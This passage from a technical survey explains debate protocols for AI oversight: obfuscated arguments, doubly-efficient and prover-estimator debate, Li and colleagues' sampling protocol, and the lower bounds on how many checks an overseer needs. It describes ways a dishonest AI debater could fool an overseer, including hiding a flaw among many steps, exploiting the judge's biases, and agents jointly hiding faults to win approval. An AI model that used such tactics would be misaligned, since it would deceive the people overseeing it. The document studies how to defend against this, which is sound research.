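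A debater can defend a false claim F without knowing where the flaw in its argument is. It picks a related statement A that it considers about 50% likely to be true, then claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the flaw is in "if A, then F", because F is false. If A is false, the flaw is in A. The debater can split both statements again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and still only one false one, so checking one at random finds it about 0.1% of the time.

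The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. This wouldn't matter if the judge could recognise obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments can also be long and fail because of one bad step, so a dishonest critic can give the same reply to them. In one pair of honest arguments about physics, about 30 statements covered less than half of the argument, and the largest disagreement about any statement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a statement, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

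Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the factoring example understates this difficulty. Bob could tell the overseer that an error in the proof of a primality test would be far easier to find than a factor of a huge number. Alice's failure to find an error would then be some evidence that his proof is correct, whereas his own failure to find a factor would not be evidence that the number is prime. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano saw no comparable way to tell the two sides apart. Their evidence consists of worked examples, without error rates, and no one had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

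They concluded that an overseer may only be able to trust an argument if a random search would find a flaw in it were it wrong. Such an argument is either short or robust enough that only many flaws would make it fail. Later protocols use one or the other.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, remove obfuscation by having one debater write out every step of its argument in a form that the overseer could judge. The opponent can then check the steps one by one and point to one that is wrong, so it no longer has to guess where the flaw is.

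Alice cannot defend her false claim about the large number in this format. To rule out every possible factor, she would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform. Bob can write out the whole Miller–Rabin test for the same number, with every step correct.

The method is efficient for both the honest debater and the overseer. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If T is a million, that is about twenty million steps, ignoring a constant factor. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, in which a person would need to judge only a few sentences. They also prove a version for human judgements that vary at random.

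The drawback is that someone has to produce the complete argument. An agent that changes a program would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This may be much more work than writing the program. The requirement also excludes conclusions that an agent reaches by a learned shortcut and cannot explain in full. The original form of debate was attractive partly because the agents only had to expand the disputed part of the argument.

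### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate lets the agents expand only part of the argument, but no longer requires either of them to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and must say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

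Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. In the factoring example, he knows that one of the ten intervals contains a factor but not which one, so he gives each "no factor here" claim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks an interval and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the rest of the time, for an average of zero. If she says that it is too high, the gains and losses swap, and the average is still zero. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is, and in an obfuscated argument she does not.

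Code review works in a similar way. A reviewer of one enormous function can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to any. The reviewer can give low probabilities to the coder's claims that the function behaves correctly, and a coder that doesn't know where the bugs are can't show which estimates are unreasonable. To raise the estimates, the coder has to supply evidence, such as thorough tests.

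### Stability

Bob can also use doubt to attack a true argument. If the argument has 100 steps that must all be right, he can say that it certainly contains one flaw and that each step has a 1% chance of being the flawed one. He is then completely wrong about the argument but off by only 0.01 on each step. Alice knows that all the steps are right, but she can expose only an error of 0.01, whichever step she picks.

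Stability measures how much damage such small errors can do. An argument is ρ-stable if

error in the main claim ≤ ρ × largest error in any sub-claim

Here an error is the distance between a claim's estimated probability and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The bound must hold even if Bob thinks several sub-claims are likely to fail together. A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument.

Suppose a claim holds if more than half of twelve studies support it, and eight do. The claim loses its majority only if at least two of those eight fail. If Bob is off by at most ε on each study, the expected number of failures among the eight is at most 8ε. The probability of two or more failures is therefore at most 8ε/2 = 4ε, so ρ is 4. Bob can reach this limit by saying that, with probability 4ε, two randomly chosen studies among the eight will fail together.

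| Argument | Failures needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 12 studies, all 12 in favour | 6 | 2 |
| Majority of 12 studies, 8 in favour | 2 | 4 |
| Majority of 12 studies, 7 in favour | 1 | 7 |
| Proof in 12 steps, all of them necessary | 1 | 12 |

The table shows why evidence that accumulates is easier to defend than a chain of reasoning. For any argument that could fail, ρ is at least 1, because Bob can always suppose that everything the argument depends on fails at once.

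### The rules and the rewards

The protocol uses ρ to set the rewards. A debate that splits claims d times goes as follows.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns his estimate into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
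3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A second random draw, which follows Bob's probabilities, makes each sub-claim true or false. The overseer works out whether the current claim would then be true. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction.
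5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and the agents return to step 2.
6. After the last split, Alice again says in which direction Bob's estimate errs, and the overseer judges the remaining sub-claim directly. Alice gains or loses the difference between this verdict and Bob's estimate.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. Before the final verdict, Alice must also supply the underlying evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so she cannot tailor it to the sub-claim in dispute.

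The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each stage. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the initial reward has weight 1/256, the checks after the splits have weights 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the final verdict has weight 1.

A debate with a single split shows why the weights have to grow. In that debate they are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose the question is whether most of the twelve studies support the claim. Eight do, and Alice truthfully says yes. If Bob also tells the truth and answers 100%, Alice gets 1/16 of a point and nothing more. If he says 60% instead, her initial reward falls by an average of 0.4/16, or 0.025 points, and Bob saves that amount.

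Alice then says that 60% is too low. If Bob estimates the studies truthfully, his new estimates imply 100%, 0.4 higher than he said before, so he loses 0.4/4 = 0.1 points. To stay consistent, he would have to claim to doubt the studies, and because ρ is 4, he has to be off by at least 0.1 on one of them. Alice picks that study, the overseer confirms that it supports the claim, and Bob again loses at least 0.1 points. Either way, he loses at least four times as many points as his first lie saved him. If all the stages had the same weight, he would save 0.4 points with that lie and could lose as little as 0.1 later, so he could gain by lying.

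### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem applies when Alice is honest, knows the answer to the main question and to every sub-claim she uses, and makes an argument that is ρ-stable at each split. She can then earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The worked example is a case of this, because Bob's best choice was to tell the truth and give her 1/16.

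The soundness theorem covers every strategy that Alice might use, honest or not. For each of them, Bob has a strategy that holds her average payoff below

P / ρ^(d+1) + η

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small allowance. An Alice that always gives the wrong answer earns less than η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and her sub-claims are too hard for anyone to answer.

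Bob can make η smaller by computing more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound his computation by an expression that grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three sub-claims and about 69 billion for twelve. The bound may be pessimistic, but the proof gives Bob a practical strategy only if each claim splits into a few parts.

Together these results limit how often Alice can be wrong in equilibrium. Let ε be a small number. Suppose that Alice commits to her strategy first, that she knows the necessary answers on all but a share ε of questions, and that her arguments are stable on all but a share ε. Suppose also that η is at most ε/ρ^(d+1), and that neither agent could gain that much by switching strategies. Then in every such approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which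 is more than 95% if ε is 1%.

If Alice were always honest, she would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), because each of the two assumptions about her arguments can fail on a share ε of questions. If she errs on a share γ of questions, Bob can limit her payoff to (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. In equilibrium, the payoff she loses by not always being honest cannot exceed the agents' tolerance for imperfect play, which contributes ε for each agent. Adding this 2ε to the 2ε from the assumptions and the ε from Bob's allowance η gives γ < 5ε.

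This is outcome uniqueness in the average-case sense. The theorem applies only to questions whose true answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof made of steps that the overseer could judge. It also assumes that the overseer judges those steps correctly.

### How accurate the rewards have to be

With ρ = 4 and three splits, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/4⁴ = 1/256, while a prover that is always wrong can be held to almost nothing. The difference between perfect honesty and constant error is therefore about 0.004 points, but the overseer's last verdict can change the reward by a full point.

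Even rare mistakes by the overseer can cancel such a small advantage. If Alice can steer one debate in 256 to a sub-claim that the overseer misjudges in her favour, and gains a full point each time, she earns as much as an honest prover. In the comments on the protocol's announcement, Charlie Steiner imagined an overseer that finds every negative-sounding claim improbable. Bob could copy the overseer's estimates, but they might contradict one another, and Alice could profit from the contradictions. If Bob gave consistent estimates instead, the overseer would rule against him in the end. Irving replied that systematic human bias is a big issue and could make even a complete check of the argument unsafe.

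Payoffs also vary randomly between debates. If they vary by about half a point, it takes about 65,000 debates for the typical error in the average to fall to half of 1/256. Telling an always honest prover from one that errs on 5% of questions takes about 26 million debates, because the difference in average payoff is twenty times smaller. For the equilibrium theorem to apply with ε at 1%, the agents must be within 0.00004 points of their best possible play.

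The margin is still much better than with unaided guessing. If each claim splits into twelve parts and Bob has to guess which part is wrong, he finds a single hidden flaw after three splits in only one of 1,728 debates on average.

A designer can increase the margin by using fewer splits. Using two splits instead of three raises it to 1/64. But an argument of a given size then needs more parts per split, and the bound on Bob's work grows exponentially with that number, q. Ten splits into two parts and two splits into 32 parts both reach 1,024 final steps, but 2^(3q) is 64 in the first case and about 10²⁹ in the second.

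### Why the estimator moves second

An honest Alice does not need to know Bob's strategy, because telling the truth earns her the guaranteed reward against any estimator. Bob, however, does need to know Alice's. Suppose he commits to giving each of ten sub-claims a probability of 90% whenever he knows that one of them is false but not which one. Alice can then build arguments whose flaw is always in the third sub-claim, say that his estimate for it is too high, and gain 0.9 points each time. If Alice commits to this pattern first, Bob can give the third sub-claim a probability of zero.

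The proof turns this idea into a procedure. Bob starts by treating every combination of true and false sub-claims as equally likely. If a test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish his estimates from the true answers, he adjusts the estimates to pass that test, and he repeats this until no such test can distinguish them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this takes a limited number of adjustments, so the resulting strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice's as long as the splits are small. But building it requires first knowing which tests Alice can perform.

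No one could run this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers, which take too much computation to obtain. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not whether training would find it.

Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on the announcement asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol assumes two similar models, and that Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob if he can also see her context or her reasoning. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. A later protocol by Li and colleagues makes honesty close to a dominant strategy and does not depend on who commits first.

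### What instability costs

Only the completeness theorem requires stability. If Alice's argument is true but unstable, Bob can spread small doubts over its steps and keep her reward low, so the overseer may fail to learn something that both agents know. If her argument is false, its instability doesn't help her, because Bob can still keep her reward low.

This protection does not guarantee correct answers. The equilibrium theorem also assumes stable arguments, and without them an honest prover's payoff may be no higher than a dishonest one's. The overseer can still use the average payoff as a warning sign, since it can be high only if most answers are correct. With ρ = 4, three splits and the tolerances for ε = 1%, an average payoff of 0.0035 means that Alice is right on at least 87% of questions, provided Bob plays close to his best. If the average payoff is near zero, the overseer should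 not rely on her.

This limitation affects mathematical proofs most. If the agents halve a proof of 1,024 necessary steps ten times, ρ is 2 at each split and the margin is 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. Checking one random step would give twice that margin, because it would find a single flaw once in 1,024 attempts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead write mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. They do not know whether most important questions fall neatly into one of these groups.

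### What the 2026 revision changed

The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the first version's main theorem, and also changes the rules and the definition of stability. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the original rules, under which Bob's estimate for each sub-claim could depend on whether the earlier ones were true, and Alice could challenge this conditional estimate. In the revised version, she challenges the overall probability Bob gives to the sub-claim.

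In the factoring example, suppose Alice splits the range into two halves, exactly one of which contains a factor, and Bob thinks either half is equally likely to contain it. Under the original rules, a random draw first decided whether to treat the first half as free of factors, independently of where the factor really was. If the first half was treated as free, Bob had to estimate the probability that the second half was free as 0. Alice could say that this was too low, and since the second half really is free half the time, she would gain 0.5 points on average. If the draw came out the other way, Bob's estimate had to be 1, and Alice would gain just as much by saying that it was too high.

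Alice would thus profit from a false claim without knowing where the factor was. Bob could avoid the trap by treating the two halves as unrelated, but his estimates would then imply a 25% chance that neither contained a factor, which contradicts what he knows. Under the revised rules, Alice can challenge only his overall estimate of 50%, and she gains nothing on average.

The original definition of stability also required errors to shrink from one level to the next. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an overseer that sees Bob believe each sub-claim with 90% probability should expect him to believe the main claim with about 95%. Independent evidence can shrink errors this way because it seldom all fails together, but nothing in the protocol checked that the evidence was independent. The revised definition does not rely on independence, since it lets Bob link the failures however he likes.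 It also allows errors to grow as long as the rewards grow with them. The guaranteed share of correct answers fell from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 5ε.

### How much of the problem remains

In the comments on the 2025 announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She thought the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post with Christiano, where the problem was to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. An overseer can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she wanted a way for the honest arguments to win.

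Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on the safety case for debate, asked Barnes why she was not more impressed. He argued that if most people who knew about obfuscation had thought it could let lies win, a proof that it only makes some truths hard to establish should change their minds. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. Irving agreed with her original assessment, including that the paper leaves open whether obfuscation is a problem in practice.

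The revision supports Barnes's objection that the original definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate. The new definition admits such arguments, but it may give them a margin too small to be useful, as the 1,024-step proof shows. The soundness theorem is a larger advance for someone mainly worried that a dishonest agent could win by obfuscation, because it shows that an opponent with comparable resources can, in principle, make obfuscation unprofitable without finding the flaw.

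Barnes saw two ways the rest of the problem might be solved. First, debaters might usually be able to find a short, stable argument for anything they know. She suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she doubted that debaters can always find such an argument, and gave the example of a model that has learned to translate a language from text alone and may have no argument for its translations that a person could follow. Second, a protocol might identify cases where the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. An overseer could trust long, fragile arguments in those cases, because a failure to find a flaw would be good evidence that none existed.

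The question of which hope is realistic is largely empirical. Irving said that most debate experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Pfau proposed testing debaters on questions such as whether a certain textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

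## Making honesty a dominant strategy, and what it costs in checks

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can counter a dishonest Alice only with estimates tailored to her strategy. His job is easier in a later protocol by Li and colleagues, where he picks parts of her argument at random and the overseer checks the part where he ends up. He does not need to know which parts are false or how likely they are to be false. However, Alice loses whenever her argument depends too heavily on a few sub-claims, and the overseer may need hundreds of checks to settle one question.

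### Sampling the argument

Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and says whether each one is true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining the sub-claims, such as a majority vote. Alice loses at once if her truth values do not produce her answer under that rule. Bob then calculates how sensitive the result is to errors. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit, ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, and Alice splits it in the same way. After d splits, the overseer judges the remaining sub-claim directly. Alice wins if her truth value for it is right; otherwise Bob wins.

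Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has to justify a statistical assumption from the literature. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the overseer will accept the assumption if most of them are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers qualify, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob checks one of the 66 at random and finds an error at least 26% of the time. For any number of papers, if Alice falsely claims two-thirds support, each draw has at least a 1/4 chance of finding an error, because she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers and Bob draws from two thirds of them. After eleven draws, the chance that he has found no error is at most about 4%.

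If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error among those 50 overturns the majority. Bob has a 2% chance of finding it with each draw, and only checking all 50 would rule it out. If ρ is 4, he objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses before the overseer checks anything.

### Where the probabilities come from

Bob can draw each paper with equal probability because they all count equally. For other rules, he finds the right probabilities by solving a linear program, which means maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

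A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose values, if all reversed together, would reverse the verdict. The fractional block sensitivity of an argument is the largest total weight that these blocks can carry when no sub-claim belongs to blocks weighing more than 1 in total:

maximise the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, the blocks containing i have a total weight of at most 1

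*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* treats this as a packing problem, which *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) pairs with a second problem about hitting every block. The second problem, called the dual, puts weights on the sub-claims instead:

minimise the sum of t_i over all sub-claims i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the sub-claims in B have a total weight of at least 1

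The two problems always have the same optimum, which is also the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable as defined in prover-estimator debate. Bob solves the dual and draws each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

This works because Alice's false values always form a sensitive block when her answer is wrong. Correcting them all would give the right answer and reverse the verdict. The dual gives that block a weight of at least 1, and the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which ones are false.

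For an example that is not from the paper, suppose the overseer will accept a change to a program if its login code is correct and at least two of three independent tests pass. Alice says the login code is correct and all three tests pass. A lie about the login code is enough to reverse the verdict, and so are lies about any two tests.

| Sub-claim | Weight in the dual | Chance that Bob draws it |
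|---|---|---|
| The login code is correct | 1 | 40% |
| Test 1 passes | 0.5 | 20% |
| Test 2 passes | 0.5 | 20% |
| Test 3 passes | 0.5 | 20% |

The weights add up to 2.5. A weight of 1 on the login block and 0.5 on each of the three pairs of tests also add up to 2.5, so both solutions are optimal. Bob catches a lie about the login code 40% of the time, and lies about two tests just as often. If he drew each of the four sub-claims with equal probability, he would catch a lie about the login code only 25% of the time.

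The number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with the number of sub-claims, so Bob may need a rule with some regularity to solve the program for a large split. A majority vote over 99 papers has an enormous number of blocks, but by symmetry, equal weights are best. For comparison, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on the estimator's work that exceeds 10⁸⁹ for a split into 99 parts.

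### Several splits and several runs

With more than one split, Bob has to keep landing on false sub-claims. If Alice's value for the current claim is false, either she fails one of the tests or at least one of her new values is false too, and Bob draws a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. After d splits, he has followed the falsehood to the bottom with a probability of at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d)

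With ρ = 4 and d = 3, ρ^(−d) is 1/64, so one run may expose a false answer less than 2% of the time. The overseer can repeat the debate and reject Alice's answer if she loses any run. The probability that a false answer survives m independent runs is at most (1 − ρ^(−d))^m. To push this below a small δ, the overseer needs about ρ^d × ln(1/δ) runs.

| Splits (d) | Chance that one run exposes a false answer | Runs needed for 99% | Final sub-claims in the whole tree, with 99 per split |
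|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1/4 | 17 | 99 |
| 2 | at least 1/16 | 72 | 9,801 |
| 3 | at least 1/64 | 293 | 970,299 |

Each run takes one check by the overseer, so for three splits the protocol replaces almost a million checks with 293. The saving depends on each claim splitting into many more than ρ parts. If each claim had only six parts, the tree would contain 216 final sub-claims, and checking all of them would take fewer checks than the protocol's 293.

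Repeating the debate also gives the overseer more chances to make a mistake. An honest Alice never loses a run if the overseer judges every final sub-claim correctly. But if the overseer wrongly rules against her 1% of the time, she loses at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time. The overseer would have to tolerate some losses and look at how often she loses. If its errors are random and can favor either side, an honest Alice loses 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 95% reliability takes about 760 runs.

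During training, the overseer could run each debate once and let the rewards add up over many questions. Suppose a win earns 1 point and a loss earns −1. Against a Bob that samples as instructed, an honest Alice averages 1, and an Alice that always answers falsely averages at most 0.97. This 0.03 difference is about eight times the margin of prover-estimator debate with the same ρ and number of splits. It is still small, and random errors by the overseer would make it harder to detect.

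### Any opponent and every question

Bob's probabilities depend only on the argument he is given. In prover-estimator debate, an Alice who always hid her flaw in the third sub-claim could exploit a Bob who had already committed to his estimates. In this protocol, she gains nothing by always hiding it in the same place, even if she knows the probabilities, as long as she cannot predict his random draws. An honest Alice with a sufficiently sturdy argument wins against every Bob, however much computing power he has. Neither agent has to see the other's strategy first, so the guarantee does not depend on a Stackelberg equilibrium.

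The guarantee also holds for each question separately. An average-case guarantee allowed an agent to make all its errors on the few program changes that affect password storage. In the new protocol, if Alice is honest about 9,999 changes and lies about one, an overseer that runs the debate on that change 293 times still has a 99% chance of exposing her. Doing the same for all 10,000 changes would take 2.93 million checks. An overseer that knows which changes matter most could repeat the debate only for those.

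### The verdict is fixed, but the play is not

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy but do not examine whether it is the only equilibrium. In *Secure implementation*, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many mechanisms in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy also have Nash equilibria that lead to the wrong outcome.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. If one of two bidders values the item at $10 but bids nothing, and the other values it at $5 but bids $20, the second bidder gets it for free. The first could win only by paying $20. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, yet the item goes to the bidder that values it less. Saijo and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement, that both a dominant strategy equilibrium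 and every Nash equilibrium lead to the right outcome.

Li and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their theorems. If Alice knows the true answer and a sturdy argument for it, she can win with certainty. Because the game is zero-sum, she must then win with certainty in every Nash equilibrium. If she sometimes gave the false answer, Bob could win some of those debates by sampling as instructed. So no equilibrium can contain a false answer, even if the overseer runs the debate only once. Outcome uniqueness therefore holds on every question for which Alice has such an argument.

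The equilibrium strategies are not unique. Bob loses to an honest Alice whatever he does, so he does no worse by always drawing the first sub-claim, and the two are still in equilibrium. Against this Bob, Alice could also win with a false answer by telling the truth about the first sub-claim and lying about others, as long as her argument passed the sensitivity test. Honesty is therefore only weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than lying but does not always do better. If Alice lies this way, the pair is not in equilibrium, because Bob would gain by sampling properly again. But while Alice is honest, Bob has no incentive to sample properly.

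Alice can even win every time with a false statement in her argument. In the login example, suppose all three tests pass but she says the third fails. The verdict now depends on the login code and the first two tests, so the sensitivity rises from 2.5 to 3, still below the limit of 4. The third test gets a weight of zero, so Bob never draws it. The overseer reaches the right verdict about the program, but it should not treat the rest of Alice's argument as verified.

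The overseer could remove Bob's part in this problem by running his instructions as a program, since they consist of a calculation and a random draw. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a false answer would then lose at least one run in 64, while an honest Alice with a sturdy argument would win every run. Giving the true answer would therefore be strictly better for her, though she could still choose among several winning arguments. The protocol would also become a random audit of one agent's argument rather than a contest between two AI agents.

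### When the truth has only a fragile argument

Honesty can be a losing strategy if Alice has no sturdy argument for the true answer. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If Alice reports this honestly, she loses immediately. If she claims 66 instead, her argument passes the sensitivity test and Bob has only a 24% chance of drawing one of the 16 papers she misreported, so in a single run she does better by overstating her evidence.

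Alice could also give the wrong answer and say that 66 papers fail to support the assumption. Seventeen of those values would be false, and Bob would catch her 26% of the time. The overseer can hardly tell the right answer from the wrong one after one run, and over many runs Alice loses with either answer. The overseer should then treat the question as undecided, even though both agents know the answer.

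This strictness stops the obfuscated argument about factoring. Alice makes ten claims, each that an interval contains no factor. All ten must be true, so her argument has a sensitivity of 10 and fails at the first split. But a valid chain of ten necessary steps fails for the same reason. Repeatedly halving a long proof lets it pass the test, but then, as in prover-estimator debate, the protocol works no better than checking one step at random.

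Alice needs only one sturdy argument, even if every other argument for her answer is fragile. The overseer can also allow more arguments by raising ρ, but this requires more checks. With three splits, raising ρ from 4 to 10 increases the number of runs needed to reach 99% from 293 to 4,603.

### The fewest checks any protocol could use

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn how a person would judge a question is to ask. In their proof, Bob and the overseer work together as one checker that sees the whole tree of sub-claims and can talk to Alice without limit. The checker asks for m human judgements, choosing each question based on the earlier answers.

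If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the leaves of the tree always contain a sensitive block that the checker is unlikely to look at. Reversing the human judgements on that block would reverse the correct verdict, but it would change the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right with a probability of at least 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

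In the argument from 50 papers, a checker that reads ten will therefore miss a single false one at least 80% of the time if it is in the worst place. With ρ = 4, three splits and an error of 5%, any checker needs at least 58 judgements. The sampling protocol needs 191 runs to expose a false answer with 95% probability, so a better design could save at most about 70% of the checks in this case, however it arranged the exchange or the rewards.

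The proof assumes that each final sub-claim raises a different question for the overseer. If ten sub-claims about a program all depend on which version of a library it uses, one check may settle them all. The bound also applies to a particular tree of sub-claims, so Alice may be able to lower it by splitting the claim in a more robust way.

### Whose checks count

Other protocols need far fewer checks by the overseer, which seems to contradict this bound. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every bit that the overseer reads from the question and the debate. If an answer takes s logic gates to compute, the overseer needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits with cross-examination, in which Bob points to one step for the overseer to check. For a trillion gates, that is 43 bits.

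They also show that this is close to the minimum. An overseer that reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on what it has already read, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the overseer must be able to reach every bit, so it needs to read about 20 bits in a debate. Letting the overseer choose at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. The paper's claim that around 20 bits suffice regardless of difficulty is slightly overstated, because its upper bound grows slowly with the size of the computation.

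The problems that debate can decide when the judge reads only a logarithmic number of bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which a computer can solve with moderate memory and a hint that depends only on the question's length. Proving that some efficiently checkable problem needs even log₂ n + 6 bits, where n is the question's length, would show that it needs at least 8n logic gates. The best known lower bound on gates for such problems is about 5n, so researchers are unlikely to prove soon that the judge must read many more bits.

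These results assume that Bob can find the wrong step, and they don't count the human judgements he looks up to do so. The bound of Li and colleagues counts every one, so the two do not conflict. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, one agent writes out the whole argument. The overseer can then settle the tree of papers with one check, but the agents have to work through up to 970,299 final sub-claims. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the agents would do this by predicting human judgements from what they learned in training, and only the overseer's checks would require real people.

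This suggests a way to combine the two methods that neither paper proposes. Bob could debate Alice 293 times, predict the overseer's judgement at the end of each run, and then send the overseer only one sub-claim he believes is false. If his predictions are accurate, he exposes a false answer with 99% probability, and the overseer makes one check instead of 293. If he sends a true sub-claim, Alice wins. The bound still holds because his predictions count as judgements, but they take computing time instead of people's time. The scheme fails where Bob cannot predict the overseer's judgement.

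A fixed number of human judgements can still be large. When people's answers vary at random, the number of judgements that doubly-efficient debate requires grows with K², where K limits how much a small shift in the probability of each answer can change the probability of the final verdict. Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than necessary, but the theorem alone does not show that a practical number would be enough.

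Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when the agents have limited computing power or when the debate depends on human values that they can learn only by asking.

### Structure that could reduce the checks

If human judgement had some known structure, a checker could learn about many answers from one. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study two kinds of structure that let an overseer check a single AI agent without an opponent.

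The first is robustness: the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgements changes. The agent commits to a full list of questions and answers, using a cryptographic seal that would reveal any later change. It then proves that the list leads to its conclusion, without the overseer having to read the whole list. The overseer opens and checks about 1/ε random entries. If ε is 1%, this takes about a hundred checks, however long the list is. The guarantee depends on the agent lacking the computing power to break the seal.

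The lower bound still applies under robustness. Li and colleagues describe robustness as a special case of low block sensitivity in which the overseer draws all the entries evenly. In the example of the 66 papers, an even draw from all 99 finds a false one at least 17% of the time, compared with 26% for Bob's draw from the 66 that matter. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such single-agent method can work for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the overseer has to check them all.

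The second kind of structure does escape the bound. Chen and colleagues show that one check is enough if a low-degree polynomial describes all the answers. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so checking a random point will almost certainly expose someone who claims the wrong line. Two different low-degree polynomials likewise can agree at only a small share of points, so a single false answer changes the polynomial almost everywhere.

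A database can be extended into such a polynomial if the overseer has a trustworthy way to compute the polynomial's values between the original entries, but a person has no answers to give there. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these algebraic methods could work for human judgement, because the overseer would essentially need to read the code that produces the judgement. They suggest looking instead for a weaker assumption about human judgement, or for a protocol that uses Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

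## Agents that want to steer the overseer's decision

So far, the agents have wanted the points the overseer awards. An agent may instead care about what the overseer decides. A coding agent may want its change approved regardless of how its arguments score, and a medical model may favour its sponsor's drugs. Economists have studied such advisers since the 1980s, mostly in models where the overseer listens and decides but cannot reward or punish anyone.

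What the overseer learns depends on how the agents can share information. They may be able to withhold evidence but not forge it, as with signed test logs. They may only be able to make claims that the overseer cannot check. Or they may commit in advance to a way of revealing information, such as a test whose result the overseer will see whatever it is.

It is easy to make full disclosure an equilibrium when two agents hold the same evidence and cannot forge it. If one agent discloses everything, nothing the other shows or hides can change what the overseer knows, so neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. This holds even if both agents want to mislead the overseer, so the existence of this equilibrium offers little protection. It is harder to rule out equilibria in which both agents hide evidence. Suppose 10% of programs are faulty, the overseer approves any program without a known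 fault, and both agents want approval. It is then also an equilibrium for both to hide every fault, since neither gains by revealing one.

### Evidence that agents can hide but not forge

An overseer can sometimes get the truth from a single agent by treating silence as bad news. Suppose a coder holds a test score from 1 to 10 and wants the overseer to think it is high. A coder with a 10 will show it. The overseer can then infer that a hidden score is at most 9, so a coder with a 9 shows it too, and the same reasoning applies down to the lowest scores. The argument fails if the coder might not have run the test, because a silent coder may then have no score to show.

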